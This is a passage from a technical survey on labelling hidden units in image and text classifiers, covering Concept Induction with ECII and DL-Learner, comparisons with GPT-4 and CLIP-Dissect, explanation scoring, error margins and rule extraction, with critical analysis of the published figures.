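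A person can search by hand with six photographs and three candidates, but the search is very hard in general. Jung and colleagues proved that, for ALCI, even deciding whether a weakly separating expression exists takes at least exponential time in the worst case. For a somewhat richer language, they proved that no algorithm can decide it in every case. A plain class hierarchy is much easier to reason about, but a large one still allows too many combinations to test them all.

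DL-Learner, the most established program, builds new candidates by modifying earlier ones, scores them and continues from the best. For each score it calls a reasoner, a separate program that works out what K entails, and these calls take most of the time. *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (Sarker and Hitzler, 2018) introduces ECII, which avoids these repeated calls by running the reasoner once, to list the classes that each object and photograph belongs to. With its default settings, ECII then forms combinations of up to three classes, keeps the 50 best, joins up to three of those with "or", and scores the results by checking the lists.

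The tradeoff is that ECII can express less than DL-Learner. It can express "contains a vehicle that is not a bicycle" but not "contains no bicycle", because its solutions allow "not" only inside the description of an object. It also considers only a limited number of nested expressions, which it has to choose in advance. DL-Learner can in principle search through all of these expressions.

Sarker and Hitzler compared the two on standard test problems and on data from ADE20K. The number of axioms is the number of statements in K, and the accuracy is coverage, calculated with a full reasoner:

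| Problem | Axioms | DL-Learner: seconds | Accuracy | ECII: seconds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | 273 | 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.05 | 1.000 |
| Moral Reasoner | 4,666 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 5.5 | 0.785 |
| ADE20K I | 4,714 | 577 | 0.926 | 2.0 | 0.416 |
| ADE20K II | 7,300 | 983 | 1.000 | 20.8 | 0.673 |
| ADE20K III | 12,193 | 4,500 (time limit) | 0.375 | 51 | 0.937 |

DL-Learner is the better choice whenever it can finish. It couldn't finish on the third set of ADE20K data, where its best answer after 75 minutes amounted to "the image contains something". Someone who wants to label dozens of units against a hierarchy of two million classes has little choice but to use ECII or a similar tool.

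By default, ECII discards every class that occurs in both the positive and the negative examples, which can make it miss the best label. In the worked example, this removes "road" and "tree" from the start, and the bicycle behind the sofa then removes "bicycle" and "vehicle". The best remaining label is "contains a bus or a tram", with a coverage of 0.83, although a perfect label exists. Users can turn the default off. On ADE20K I, doing so raised ECII's own estimate of its accuracy from 0.74 to 1.00 but lengthened a run from 2 seconds to 24.

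### From activations to a tested label

The network in the 2026 study is a ResNet50V2 that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, street and skyscraper, with an accuracy of about 86% on validation images. The layer before the output has 64 units. Dalal and colleagues label each of them as follows:

1. They run 1,370 ADE20K photographs through the network. P is every photograph that brings the unit to at least 80% of its highest activation, and N is every photograph that leaves it at 20% or less. They drop the photographs in between.
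2. They link the photographs to a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. They use only the names of the annotated objects, and a name has to match the name of a class exactly.
3. They run ECII and keep the expression with the highest coverage as the unit's label.
4. They search Google Images for the label and download up to 200 pictures. They show the network 80% of these target images, and they consider the label confirmed if at least 80% of those activate the unit.
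5. With the remaining pictures, they test whether the unit's activation tends to be higher for target images than for images they retrieved for other labels. They use the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares ranks and so does not assume a normal distribution.

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, applies these steps to unit 1. The unit's highest activation was 10.90, so P contained the photographs that activated it at 8.72 or above and N those at 2.18 or below. ECII returned "cross_walk" with a coverage of 0.994. A search for that word produced 233 new pictures. Of the 186 in the first batch, 165 (88.7%) activated the unit, which confirmed the label.

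The researchers admit that the thresholds of 80% and 20% are guesses. Their first study had compared three other ways of choosing P and N on 29 units, and the choice hardly mattered. With all three, the same 11 units responded to more than 90% of their new images, and the same 10 responded to fewer than 1%. But they tested each unit only on images for its own labels. A unit that fires on nearly everything would score close to 100% with any label, so this comparison could not have shown which thresholds give better labels. The later studies greatly improved the test by adding images for other labels.

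It is also unclear what counts as activating the unit in step 4. The published description requires an image to reach 80% of the unit's highest activation, a threshold of 8.72 for unit 1. But on the held-out crosswalk pictures, 91% of which were counted as activating the unit, its average activation was only 4.17. If 91% of them had reached 8.72, the average would have been at least 7.9. Dalal and colleagues also report identical rates for several units in a later table that counts any activation above zero. The rates below therefore almost certainly use that lower threshold.

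### How many labels survived

No photograph activated 14 of the 64 units, which left 50 to label. Of those 50 labels, 20 passed the 80% rule, and 19 of the 20 also passed the test on held-out images. These are some of the good and bad ones:

| Unit | Label | Coverage | Target images that activate the unit | Other images that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | open fireplace, coffee table | 0.992 | 88.5% | 16.4% |
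| 1 | crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| 0 | building | 0.997 | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| 43 | central reservation | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| 62 | sideboard | 0.991 | 21.0% | 29.7% |
| 60 | paper towels, jar | 0.999 | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Coverage did not predict which labels would be confirmed. It averaged 0.993 for the 20 confirmed labels and 0.992 for the 30 others. This is probably because N is much larger than P, since few photographs come within 20% of a unit's highest activation. An expression therefore scores well just by not fitting the negatives, and a rare pair of objects such as paper towels and a jar will do that whatever the unit responds to. Discarding the classes that P and N share would worsen the problem, because it removes the common objects first. Giving P and N equal weight in the score would be an easy improvement.

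The 80% rule measures recall, so it can also let bad labels through. Unit 43 fires on nearly all pictures of central reservations, the strips between the two directions of a motorway, but also on 85% of other images. Of the 20 units with confirmed labels, 13 fired on more than half of the other images. The test on held-out images gives some protection because it compares activation strengths. Unit 43 passed it with an average activation of 7.43 for its label and 3.71 for other images. The label "building" failed, with averages of 2.08 and 1.81.

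A label can pass both tests and still be imprecise. About a fifth of the held-out images that activated unit 1 were crosswalk pictures, because the held-out set had many more pictures of other things. Some of those other pictures may also have shown crosswalks, since a picture's label is only the search term used to find it. Dalal and colleagues therefore calculate an error margin for each label, which depends on how strongly the unit fires.

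### The comparison with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

Dalal and colleagues labelled the same units with two other methods. The first, CLIP-Dissect, uses the image-and-text model CLIP to choose a label from a list of 20,000 common English words. For the second, they gave GPT-4 the names of the objects in P and in a small selection from N, and asked what the photographs in P had that the others lacked.

| Method | Labels that passed the 80% rule | Also passed on held-out images | Different labels among those |
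|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |

They conclude that Concept Induction performed best in this evaluation, which is true if one counts different labels. That is an odd measure, because if three units all respond to living rooms, giving all three the same label is correct. GPT-4's total also counts "kitchen" and "kitchen scene" as different labels. GPT-4 performed best for someone who wants as many units as possible to have a label that passes.

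GPT-4 probably did better because it could name scenes. Its labels include "bathroom", "bedroom" and "living room", which are among the network's ten possible answers, so we would expect many units in the last hidden layer to respond to them. ECII was given only lists of objects. The earlier preprint explains that Dalal and colleagues deliberately left the scene categories out of the background knowledge. For unit 8, ECII returned "shower stall, cistern" and GPT-4 returned "bathroom", and both labels passed easily. Most pictures of shower stalls show bathrooms, so these tests can't determine which label is right without pictures of bathrooms that have no shower stall.

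The label "crosswalk" for unit 1 has the same problem. GPT-4 labelled the unit "street scene", and 92% of images for that label activated it, against 30% of other images. The figures for "crosswalk" were 89% and 29%. Each method used its own set of other images, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they give no reason to think that the unit responds specifically to crosswalks.

In a separate experiment, Dalal and colleagues asked 300 people to compare descriptions of what distinguished two sets of photographs, such as bakeries and apartment buildings. After excluding inattentive participants, they found that people preferred GPT-4's description to ECII's 63% of the time, and a human's description to ECII's 83% of the time. ECII's advantage is that a person can check its inference and a specialist can replace its vocabulary, for instance with a medical hierarchy for use in a hospital.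 Whether that is worth the extra work depends on who will read the labels.

### Texture labels in farm photographs

The scene study covered a single layer. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) examined three depths in each of four image networks, using five sets of farm and plant photographs, to find out what the networks pick up from backgrounds. In earlier work, networks had classified these photographs from tiny patches that mostly missed the plant, sometimes with high accuracy (91% on one two-class set).

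Patches of 20 by 20 pixels contain hardly any objects to annotate, so the background knowledge K consists of measurements here. A program calculates 338 measurements for each patch, grouped into 13 families such as edge strength, coarseness of texture and responses to striped filters (Gabor features). The researchers divide the range of each measurement into intervals and treat each interval as a class. A typical statement in K is that one of a patch's Gabor features lies between 0.105 and 0.150. K is small enough for the researchers to use DL-Learner, with a closed-world reasoner and a limit of 60 seconds per run.

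P and N are much as before, except that N leaves out patches with an activation of exactly zero. The researchers used 70% of the patches to find an expression and the other 30% to test it. An expression passed if the held-out patches that fitted it activated the unit significantly more than the rest, with at least a medium effect size. This meant that the probability of a fitting patch activating the unit more than a non-fitting one had to exceed the probability of the reverse by at least 0.33.

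The researchers started with 105,000 cases, each pairing a unit with a family of measurements. DL-Learner returned an expression in 77,027 of them, 48,013 were suitable for testing, and 13,164 passed, which is 27.4% of the tested cases and 12.5% of all cases. Chance can't explain this result, since it should have made at most about 2,400 of the tested cases significant, and over 22,000 were. One unit can appear with several families, so 27.4% is not the share of units with a valid label. The units also weren't typical, because the researchers picked 50 per layer for their high variance and their correlation with the network's confidence.

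The pass rate fell with depth, from an average of 40.2% at middle layers to 26.9% further on and 12.0% at deep layers. Some of this drop comes from the design, because the researchers asked a language model which feature families to test at each depth. They tested edge and Gabor features, which had the highest pass rates (64.5% and 60.9%), only at middle layers. The rate also fell within single families. For Tamura features, which measure properties like coarseness and contrast, it fell from 55.2% at middle layers to 46.6% and then 33.6%.

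This doesn't mean that deep layers have fewer localised concepts. A deep unit that detects leaves can't get a good label from a vocabulary of edges and stripes, and it has nothing to detect in a patch of bare soil. In the scene classifier's last hidden layer, 20 of the 50 active units got a confirmed label when the vocabulary consisted of objects.

The high rates at middle layers call for similar caution, because the study has no untrained network for comparison. An interval of Gabor values is also barely a concept, since few people could recognise one by sight.

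### What a failed label shows about localisation

Thirty of the 50 labels in the scene study failed, but a failed label does not show that the unit lacks a clear concept. For 13 of those 30 units, GPT-4 or CLIP-Dissect found a label that passed the same 80% rule, so the original search or its vocabulary was at fault. Unit 62 was activated by 21% of the target images for "sideboard" and 95% of those for "dining room". For unit 38, the figures were 28% for ECII's label, "letter box, go-cart", and 95% for "living room".

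The test images can be at fault too. Dalal and colleagues noticed that in the first study, a search for "edifice" returned pictures of a wristwatch with that name. Many of the crosswalk pictures that failed to activate unit 1 were computer graphics, which the network had never seen in training. A label can also be too broad, like "car" for a unit that detects taxis.

Conversely, a unit that mixes concepts can pass. For example, the unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars would probably pass with the label "cat face".

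Better evidence about localisation comes from comparing a unit with its whole layer. Dalal and colleagues split the labels from Concept Induction into 69 single concepts and trained a probe for each on all 64 activations. All but one of the probes recognised new images with at least 80% accuracy. Yet 41 of the concepts occur only in labels that failed. So for at least 40 concepts, the whole layer seems to carry the information even though the units labelled with them don't signal it reliably.

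A distributed code would produce this pattern, but so would a correlation between paper towels and rooms. The network learned to recognise kitchens and bathrooms, where paper towels are mostly found, so a probe could do well on paper towels by recognising the room, even if the layer had no information about paper towels. Ruling this out would require repeating the comparison on pictures of kitchens with and without paper towels.

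## Other ways to describe a unit, and how far a description can be trusted

A unit may respond to two unrelated things, or strongly to one thing and weakly to another, and a single label can't express either. So researchers have also described units with logical formulas, weighted sums of concepts and whole sentences. These often fit a unit's activations better than a label does, but a description can fit every example in a study and still be wrong about what the unit represents.

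### Formulas found by search

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, combined labels like those of Network Dissection using "and", "or" and "not". The formula "cat face or car front" can describe a polysemantic unit better than either label alone. They found that many units in image classifiers respond to abstract but coherent concepts, while others detect several unrelated things. In networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, units had learned shallow rules about particular words.

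The method picks the formula with the highest IoU between the places where the formula is true and the places where the unit fires. IoU excludes places where the formula is false and the unit doesn't fire, so a large set of easy negatives can't inflate it as it can the coverage score in Concept Induction.

There are usually far too many formulas to test them all. Mu and Andreas use beam search, which scores every label, keeps the best few, extends each by one more label, and again keeps the best few. This can miss the best formula. Suppose a collection has 30 vehicles and 30 red things, and a unit fires on exactly the 10 red vehicles. Eight of the vehicles are buses, and five of those are red. The IoU is 0.33 for "vehicle", 0.33 for "red" and 0.38 for "bus". A search that keeps only the best label extends "bus" to "red and bus", which has an IoU of 0.5, and never tests "red and vehicle",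 which has an IoU of 1.

Keeping more labels at each step solves this case, but beam search can't guarantee the best formula in general. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search that is guaranteed to find it. The paper also speeds up beam search by first estimating each formula's IoU and calculating the exact value only if the estimate is high enough to compete with the formulas already kept.

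### Weighted sums of concepts

A formula is either true or false, so it can describe when a unit fires but not how strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, predict the activation itself:

activation ≈ w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

Here P is the probability that the input contains the concept, and the weights w are how much each concept adds to the activation. The Titanic neuron has an activation of 10 on text about the ship and 4 on text about other voyages, so its description is 4 × voyage + 6 × Titanic.

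Oikarinen and Weng get the probabilities from labelled data or from SigLIP, a model that compares images with text. They use a regression with an L1 penalty on the weights to find promising concepts. They then add these one at a time, up to ten, and stop when another concept no longer improves the prediction enough.

One unit in a late layer of the image classifier ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds. Methods that use only its strongest activations describe it as a snow unit. At lower activations it responds mainly to dogs, and only the weighted sum captured both responses. Sled dogs might link the two, but nobody has checked.

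To measure the effect of weaker activations, Oikarinen and Weng set each unit to zero and added up the absolute changes in accuracy and loss. Of 50,000 images, the 100 that activated a unit most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. The top 2% accounted for 10%, and the top half for 77%. So an image near the top matters more than an average one, but most of the effect comes from the other images. Neurons in language models may be different, since Tigges and colleagues found that the influence of these neurons comes mostly from extreme activations.

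On new images, the activations predicted by the weighted sums had an average correlation of 0.38 with the actual activations of late units in ResNet-50, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.12 for Network Dissection. The weighted sums had an advantage because they could use ten concepts, while the other methods used one. Even so, a correlation of 0.38 leaves about 86% of the variation unexplained. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the real activations in the network with the predicted ones. This avoided only 7% of the change in loss caused by replacing a unit's activation with its average.

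A weighted sum also represents "and" poorly. If "red" and "vehicle" each have a weight of 1, a red vehicle gets 2, but a red door and a blue car still get 1 each, although a unit for red vehicles does not respond to either. The formula "red and vehicle" describes that unit exactly.

### Sentences from a language model

A sentence can state conditions that are hard to express by combining concepts from a list, such as "the first word after a quotation ends". In OpenAI's 2023 project, as Oikarinen and Weng describe it, GPT-4 received the five text excerpts that most activated a neuron and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on five to ten new excerpts.

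The judge test that Tigges and colleagues used is simpler, but its score depends heavily on which non-activating passages are chosen. Suppose a neuron fires only on French legal text and its description is "French text". With 50 activating passages and 50 random English ones, a good judge gets all 100 right. If the 50 non-activating passages are French recipes instead, the judge gets only 50 right, because the description fits all 100.

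Oikarinen and Weng recommend using one model to write a description and another to test it. If both models make the same error about a word's meaning, the description can score highly even though a person would find it misleading.

### From "fits the examples" to "represents the concept"

Suppose a search finds a description E that fits the activating inputs P and none of the non-activating inputs N. Concluding that the unit represents E requires these assumptions:

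- The vocabulary contains the right concept.
- N includes near misses, which resemble the inputs in P but lack E.
- The threshold does not discard informative activations in the middle of the range.
- E also fits the unit's activations on new data.

In *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues labelled the hidden units of a network that sorts short news items into world, sports, business and technology. For each unit, they took characteristic nouns from the items that activated it and looked them up in WordNet, a database of word meanings. WordNet supplied the wrong meanings for some of these nouns. Four units got labels that included "oil, lipid", and three got "stocks, framework". These units presumably respond to business news about oil and shares, but the labels refer to oil as a kind of fat and stocks as a wooden frame.

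A search returns its best candidate even when every candidate is wrong. Researchers can reduce this risk by using a vocabulary from the right field or, as in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), one that doesn't have to be fixed in advance. They can also set a minimum score and leave a unit unlabelled if no candidate reaches it.

The crosswalk unit in the scene classifier shows why hard negatives are needed. "Crosswalk" had a coverage of 0.994, but Dalal and colleagues note that "bushes, bush" had 0.993, and 48% of the pictures for that label activated the unit. The negative examples barely distinguished the two labels, probably because many streets have both. Adding hard negatives, such as photographs of streets with bushes but no crosswalk, would fix this. Labels that score almost as high as the top one are an easy guide to which hard negatives to collect.

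The threshold would give the snow-and-dog unit an incomplete label. Concept Induction, as Dalal and colleagues use it, drops every input that activates a unit at between 20% and 80% of its maximum. It would probably drop many of the dog images and might even treat others as negative examples, so the search would return a label about snow. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide the activations into several ranges and search for a formula for each. This makes the descriptions more complete but longer. With five ranges, a unit can need 15 concepts, which Oikarinen and Weng consider hard to understand.

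New data matter because, with a large vocabulary, some concepts are likely to fit by chance. Suppose P and N contain five photographs each, and each candidate concept appears at random in half of all photographs. The probability that a given concept is in all five positives and none of the negatives is 1 in 1,024, so about ten of 10,000 such concepts would separate P from N perfectly.

The usual remedy is to test the label on newly retrieved pictures. Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues did this for a second scene classifier. All 64 of its labels had a coverage of at least 0.88, but only 32 passed the 80% rule. The label "little bear, cabinet dresser" had a coverage of 0.96, yet none of the pictures retrieved for it activated the unit, while 55% of other pictures did.

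Small tests still let bad labels through. For the news classifier, GPT-4 wrote ten test sentences for each label, and a label passed if at least eight of them activated the unit. Of the 31 labels that passed, only 25 passed again on ten new sentences. The six that failed included both of the "oil, lipid" labels that had passed the first time.

Even if all four assumptions hold, one still needs ablation to find out whether the network uses the unit.

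### Scores that favour the wrong description

A common test is to check how many of the inputs that activate a unit most fit the description. Suppose a unit fires on all 100 cats in a set of 1,000 photographs, and the ten strongest activations happen to come from black cats:

| Description | Photographs it fits | Fits among the top ten | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cat | 20 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Cat | 100 | 10 | 1.00 |
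| Animal | 300 | 10 | 0.33 |

The ten inputs that activate a unit most strongly can't show whether a description is correct, too narrow or too broad. Suppose a unit detects cats and its top ten inputs are all black cats. "Black cat", "cat" and "animal" fit all ten equally well, and a small change can make either wrong description score best. If a black dog replaces one of the cats, "animal" fits all ten and "cat" only nine. If the test instead contrasts the original ten with inputs that activate the unit more weakly, cats of other colours count as negatives, so "black cat" scores best.

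Oikarinen and colleagues designed their two sanity checks to catch these mistakes. The missing labels test deletes half of the correct labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds as many wrong labels as there are correct ones, which imitates a description that is too broad.

The researchers put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted the units for which a score fell by more than 0.001. To pass, it had to do so for over 90% of units in both tests. They applied this standard to real units from image and language models and to simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. These are some of the results for real units:

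| Score | Units for which it fell, missing labels | Units for which it fell, extra labels | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | fail |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
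| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |
| Difference between means | 59.8% | 99.3% | fail |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | fail |

(Precision and recall have the same meanings here as in earlier sections, so the names are the reverse of the paper's.)

Adding labels to inputs can't lower precision, so precision never penalises a description for being too broad. The same is true of the top-ten test, which is precision at a very high threshold. Accuracy fails mainly on rare concepts. Suppose a unit fires on only the four inputs, out of 10,000, that have its concept. Removing two of the four labels lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.9998, and adding four wrong labels instead lowers it to 0.9996. IoU falls to 0.5 in both cases.

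This casts doubt on how Dalal and colleagues chose and confirmed their labels, because coverage is a form of accuracy and the 80% rule uses recall.

The last row of the table covers a common shortcut with language models. To save computing time, researchers take half of their test inputs from those that activate the unit most strongly and choose the other half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues think this sampling explains why some of GPT-4's explanations had very high correlations but fairly low F1-scores.

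A second experiment used units whose meaning was already known, such as the output units of classifiers, and tested whether each score ranked right descriptions above wrong ones, with 1 being a perfect ranking. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by IoU and the F1-score at 0.81. Recall reached 0.80 despite failing the sanity checks. A score that fails those checks can apparently still be useful for ranking, perhaps because most of the wrong candidates were unrelated to the right one rather than slightly too narrow. Descriptions of hidden units may be harder to rank, since ordinary training doesn't give each hidden unit a single known concept.

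### Error margins and rare concepts

To show how reliable labels read off a running network are, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, attach an error margin to each label. The margin is the percentage of images without the concept that activate the unit above a chosen threshold. For unit 62 of the scene classifier and the label "buffet", it is 32.7% for any activation above zero, 12.4% above a fifth of the unit's maximum, and 0.8% above three fifths.

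They conclude that when unit 62 exceeds a fifth of its maximum, "buffet" is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. This doesn't follow. The 12.4% is the share of other images that activate the unit, while the user needs the share of activating images that show something else. That depends on how common buffets are:

share of activations for which the label is right = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of images that show a buffet, r is the unit's recall for buffets, and f is the error margin. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images show buffets. Recall was 83.6% for activations above zero and can't be higher at a higher threshold, so at most 84 buffets activate the unit. About 1,225 other images do too. The label is then right at most 6% of the time.

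The next table repeats this calculation for other frequencies. Its middle column uses the 25.8% margin that Dalal and colleagues measured on photographs from ADE20K. All the figures are upper limits, because they assume recall stays at 83.6%.

| Images that show a buffet | Above a fifth of maximum, f = 12.4% | Above a fifth of maximum, f = 25.8% | Above three fifths of maximum, f = 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
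| 50% | 87% | 76% | 99% |
| 10% | 43% | 26% | 92% |
| 1% | 6% | 3% | 51% |

The original claim is true only if more than half of all images show buffets. The last column is probably much too optimistic, since few buffet images may activate the unit that strongly. If only 20% do, the 51% drops to 20%.

The margins also have to hold for new images. Dalal and colleagues calculated them from pictures they found with a search engine and checked them on 1,050 ADE20K photographs. At a fifth of the maximum, the margin fell for 28 of 33 labels. But it rose for "buffet", as the table shows, and from 6.8% to 16.4% for "crosswalk". It rose for all five of the single-unit labels that had the lowest margins to begin with, which are the ones a user would have trusted most.

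Requiring several units to be active together can lower the margin. Unit 22 has an activation above zero on 99.4% of skyscraper pictures and 54.9% of others. Units 22, 26, 54 and 63 are all active on 80.6% of skyscraper pictures but only 13.1% of others. If one picture in ten shows a skyscraper, 17% of the pictures that activate unit 22 show one, compared with 41% of those that activate all four units. The group is therefore a better skyscraper detector, though it misses more skyscrapers.

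Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues define "error margin" differently, as recall minus the share of other images that activate the unit, so a larger margin is better. For a crosswalk unit in their second scene classifier, it is 81.3% − 23.4%, or about 58 percentage points. If a unit is simply on or off, this margin equals the difference between means, which failed the missing labels test. It also does not account for how rare the concept is. If one image in a hundred shows a crosswalk, the label is right only about 3% of the time when the unit activates.

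A more direct method is to run the network on a random sample of the images it will have to handle, look at a hundred that activate the unit, and count how many show the concept.

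## Rules and simple reasoning over labelled activations

Once a unit has a reliable label, researchers can treat its activation as a statement about the input and combine several such statements using logic. They have used this to replace the last layers of image classifiers with readable rules, to prove what a network will output, and to correct a language model's deductions.

### From activations to statements

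The usual translation is a threshold:

wheel(x) is true if h₁(x) > θ₁, and false otherwise

Concept Induction could ignore inputs with middling activations when searching for a label, but a reasoner needs a true or false value for every input, which requires a threshold on the activation. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) chooses the threshold that leaves the least uncertainty about the network's output.

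Rules can also contain "no wheel", which most systems treat as true whenever the wheel unit is inactive. "Wheel" is reliable if the unit has high precision, while "no wheel" requires high recall. Some units meet only one of these conditions. For example, the scene classifier's unit for central reservations activates on nearly all pictures that contain one and on most that don't, so its activation is almost no evidence of a central reservation, but its inactivity is good evidence that there isn't one.

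Suppose three units have the labels "wheel", "window" and "road", each with a threshold of 0.5, and someone has written two rules:

1. If there is a wheel and a window, there is a bus.
2. If there is a bus and a road, there is traffic.

A photograph of a bus on a road gives activations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. All three statements are true, so rule 1 yields "bus" and rule 2 yields "traffic". Both conclusions are correct, and a person can trace them back to the three units.

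Suppose the first label is wrong, and the unit responds to round objects in general. A photograph of a house with a round window beside an empty road gives activations of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6. The same two steps lead to "bus" and "traffic", although the photograph shows neither. The logic is valid and the other two labels are right. With the label "round object", rule 1 would not have applied.

If the house stood on a busy street, "traffic" would be true by coincidence, and checking only the final answer would not reveal the mistake. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) warns of this problem in systems that learn concepts and then reason with them. When these systems are trained with labels for only the final answers, they can predict accurately using concepts that mix unrelated things.

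### How label errors add up

If three labels are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with a probability of

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about 51% of the time. With ten labels, the figure is 11%. For three labels to be all right 90% of the time, each has to be right about 96.5% of the time.

Errors in real networks are probably not independent, since a dark photograph can cause several units to fail at once. All three labels would be right 80% of the time if they always failed together, but only 40% of the time if no two ever did.

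A conclusion can be right even if one of the statements is wrong. For a photograph of a tree, rule 1 gives a false "bus" only if the wheel and window labels are both wrong, which happens 4% of the time. For a photograph of a bus, both labels have to be right, so the rule misses 36% of buses. Rules with "or" miss less but produce more false alarms. If a safety filter flags a text whenever any of 14 concepts is active, and each concept has an independent false-alarm rate of 5%, the filter flags 51% of harmless texts.

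### Learning rules from an image classifier

A program can also learn the rules. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, showed that a logic program can approximate the behaviour of a convolutional network's filters, though it loses some information. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, obtained more accurate and much shorter rules. Their method starts from a trained VGG-16 image classifier:

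1. Run the training images through the network. For each filter in the last convolutional layer, calculate the length of its activation map, which is the square root of the sum of the squared activations.
2. Set the filter's threshold to 0.6 times its mean length plus 0.7 times the standard deviation. Record a 1 for each image above the threshold and a 0 for the others.
3. Give the table of ones and zeros, with the class of each image, to a rule-learning program called FOLD-SE-M.
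4. Name the filters that appear in the rules.
5. Classify new images with the first rule that applies. The rules replace every layer after the last convolutional one.

FOLD-SE-M learns rules with exceptions, in the style of "birds fly unless they are penguins". It adds conditions that fit images of one class and exclude the rest. If some wrong images still fit, it swaps the positive and negative examples and learns an exception. A finished rule might read:

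bathroom if bathtub, and not bed, and no exception applies

Padalkar and colleagues name a filter using the ten annotated images that activate it most. They score each labelled object by how much of the filter's active region it fills, and the label includes every object whose score is within a set margin of the highest. If cabinets score 0.5, a door 0.4 and a drawer 0.1, a margin of 0.1 gives the label "cabinets, door".

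The paper calls this score IoU, but it is really precision, because it divides by the filter's own region rather than by the union, and so it doesn't penalise broad labels. The label comes from the ten strongest images, while the rules apply it at much lower activations. A filter with a mean length of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 has a threshold of 8.8, so even a slightly below-average response counts as "bathtub". The snow-and-dog unit, for example, would make "snow" true on many photographs of dogs.

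Padalkar and colleagues checked labels by hand on test images that the rules had classified correctly. They counted a label as right if at least one of the objects it named was visible in the filter's region, which favours labels that name more objects.

### What regularisation contributes

They repeated the procedure after retraining each network with Elite BackProp, the penalty that lets only a few filters respond freely to each class. The table shows results for the ordinary network before each arrow and for the retrained network after it. Agreement, which the researchers call fidelity, is the share of test images on which the rules and the network give the same answer. The last column gives the total number of conditions across all the rules, because the researchers do not report the number of rules.

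| Images | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Agreement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms, bedrooms | 97% | 92% → 92% | 93% → 93% | 28 → 12 |
| Bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens | 94% | 84% → 86% | 85% → 87% | 49 → 16 |
| Desert roads, forest roads, streets | 96% | 92% → 91% | 94% → 92% | 26 → 7 |
| Ten indoor scenes | 70% | 42% → 44% | 46% → 49% | 131 → 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% → 85% | 75% → 85% | 418 → 99 |
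| Average of all seven datasets | 90% | 75% → 78% | 78% → 80% | 120 → 36 |

The penalty cut the number of conditions in the rules by at least half in every dataset, and by 70% on average. Its effect on accuracy is much less certain. Most of the average gain comes from the traffic signs, where results varied widely between runs, and the gain on the other six datasets averages less than one point. The retrained networks also had 50 more passes through the training data than the ordinary ones. This extra training could explain a small gain in accuracy, but is unlikely to explain such a large drop in the number of conditions.

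Even with the penalty, the rules are 12 points less accurate than the network. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, blame the thresholds, which discard information from filters that are not simply on or off. They train the filters to be nearly binary, using a penalty that gives a few filters a target of 1 for each image and all the others a target of 0. The best version assigned filters to classes at random before training. With only 17 conditions, its rules averaged 87% accuracy and 87% agreement with the network, which was itself 90% accurate.

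These rules are short partly because the filters do more of the classification. The penalty's targets depend only on the image's class, so a filter assigned to bathrooms becomes a bathroom detector, and the rule "bathroom if filter 145 is active" explains very little. In the published pictures, such filters respond to toilets and sinks, which is plausible because these objects identify the room. But labelling the filter "toilet" makes the rule look like an inference from an object to a scene, when the training target was the scene itself. Photographs of toilets in a showroom would help to distinguish a toilet detector from a bathroom detector.

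Padalkar, Wang and Gupta propose adding a class by writing a rule such as "beach if sand and water" instead of retraining the network. This requires filters for things that several classes share, and a filter whose target is a single class is less likely to be reusable.

### Patterns that guarantee an answer

All these rules fail on some test images. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) look for activation patterns that imply a property of the output, such as "the network answers 5" or "the network's answer is correct", and try to prove the implication. Their method doesn't need the units to be labelled.

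The tool records one layer's activations on many inputs and trains a decision tree to predict the property from them. Each path that ends in training examples with the same label becomes a rule, such as "if unit 2 is on and unit 0 is off, the answer is 1". The tool checks the rule on new data and can then pass it to Marabou, a formal verifier. Marabou searches for an input that fits the rule's pattern but makes the network score a particular other answer higher than the rule's answer. If it shows that no such input exists, it has ruled out that other answer for every input that fits the pattern.

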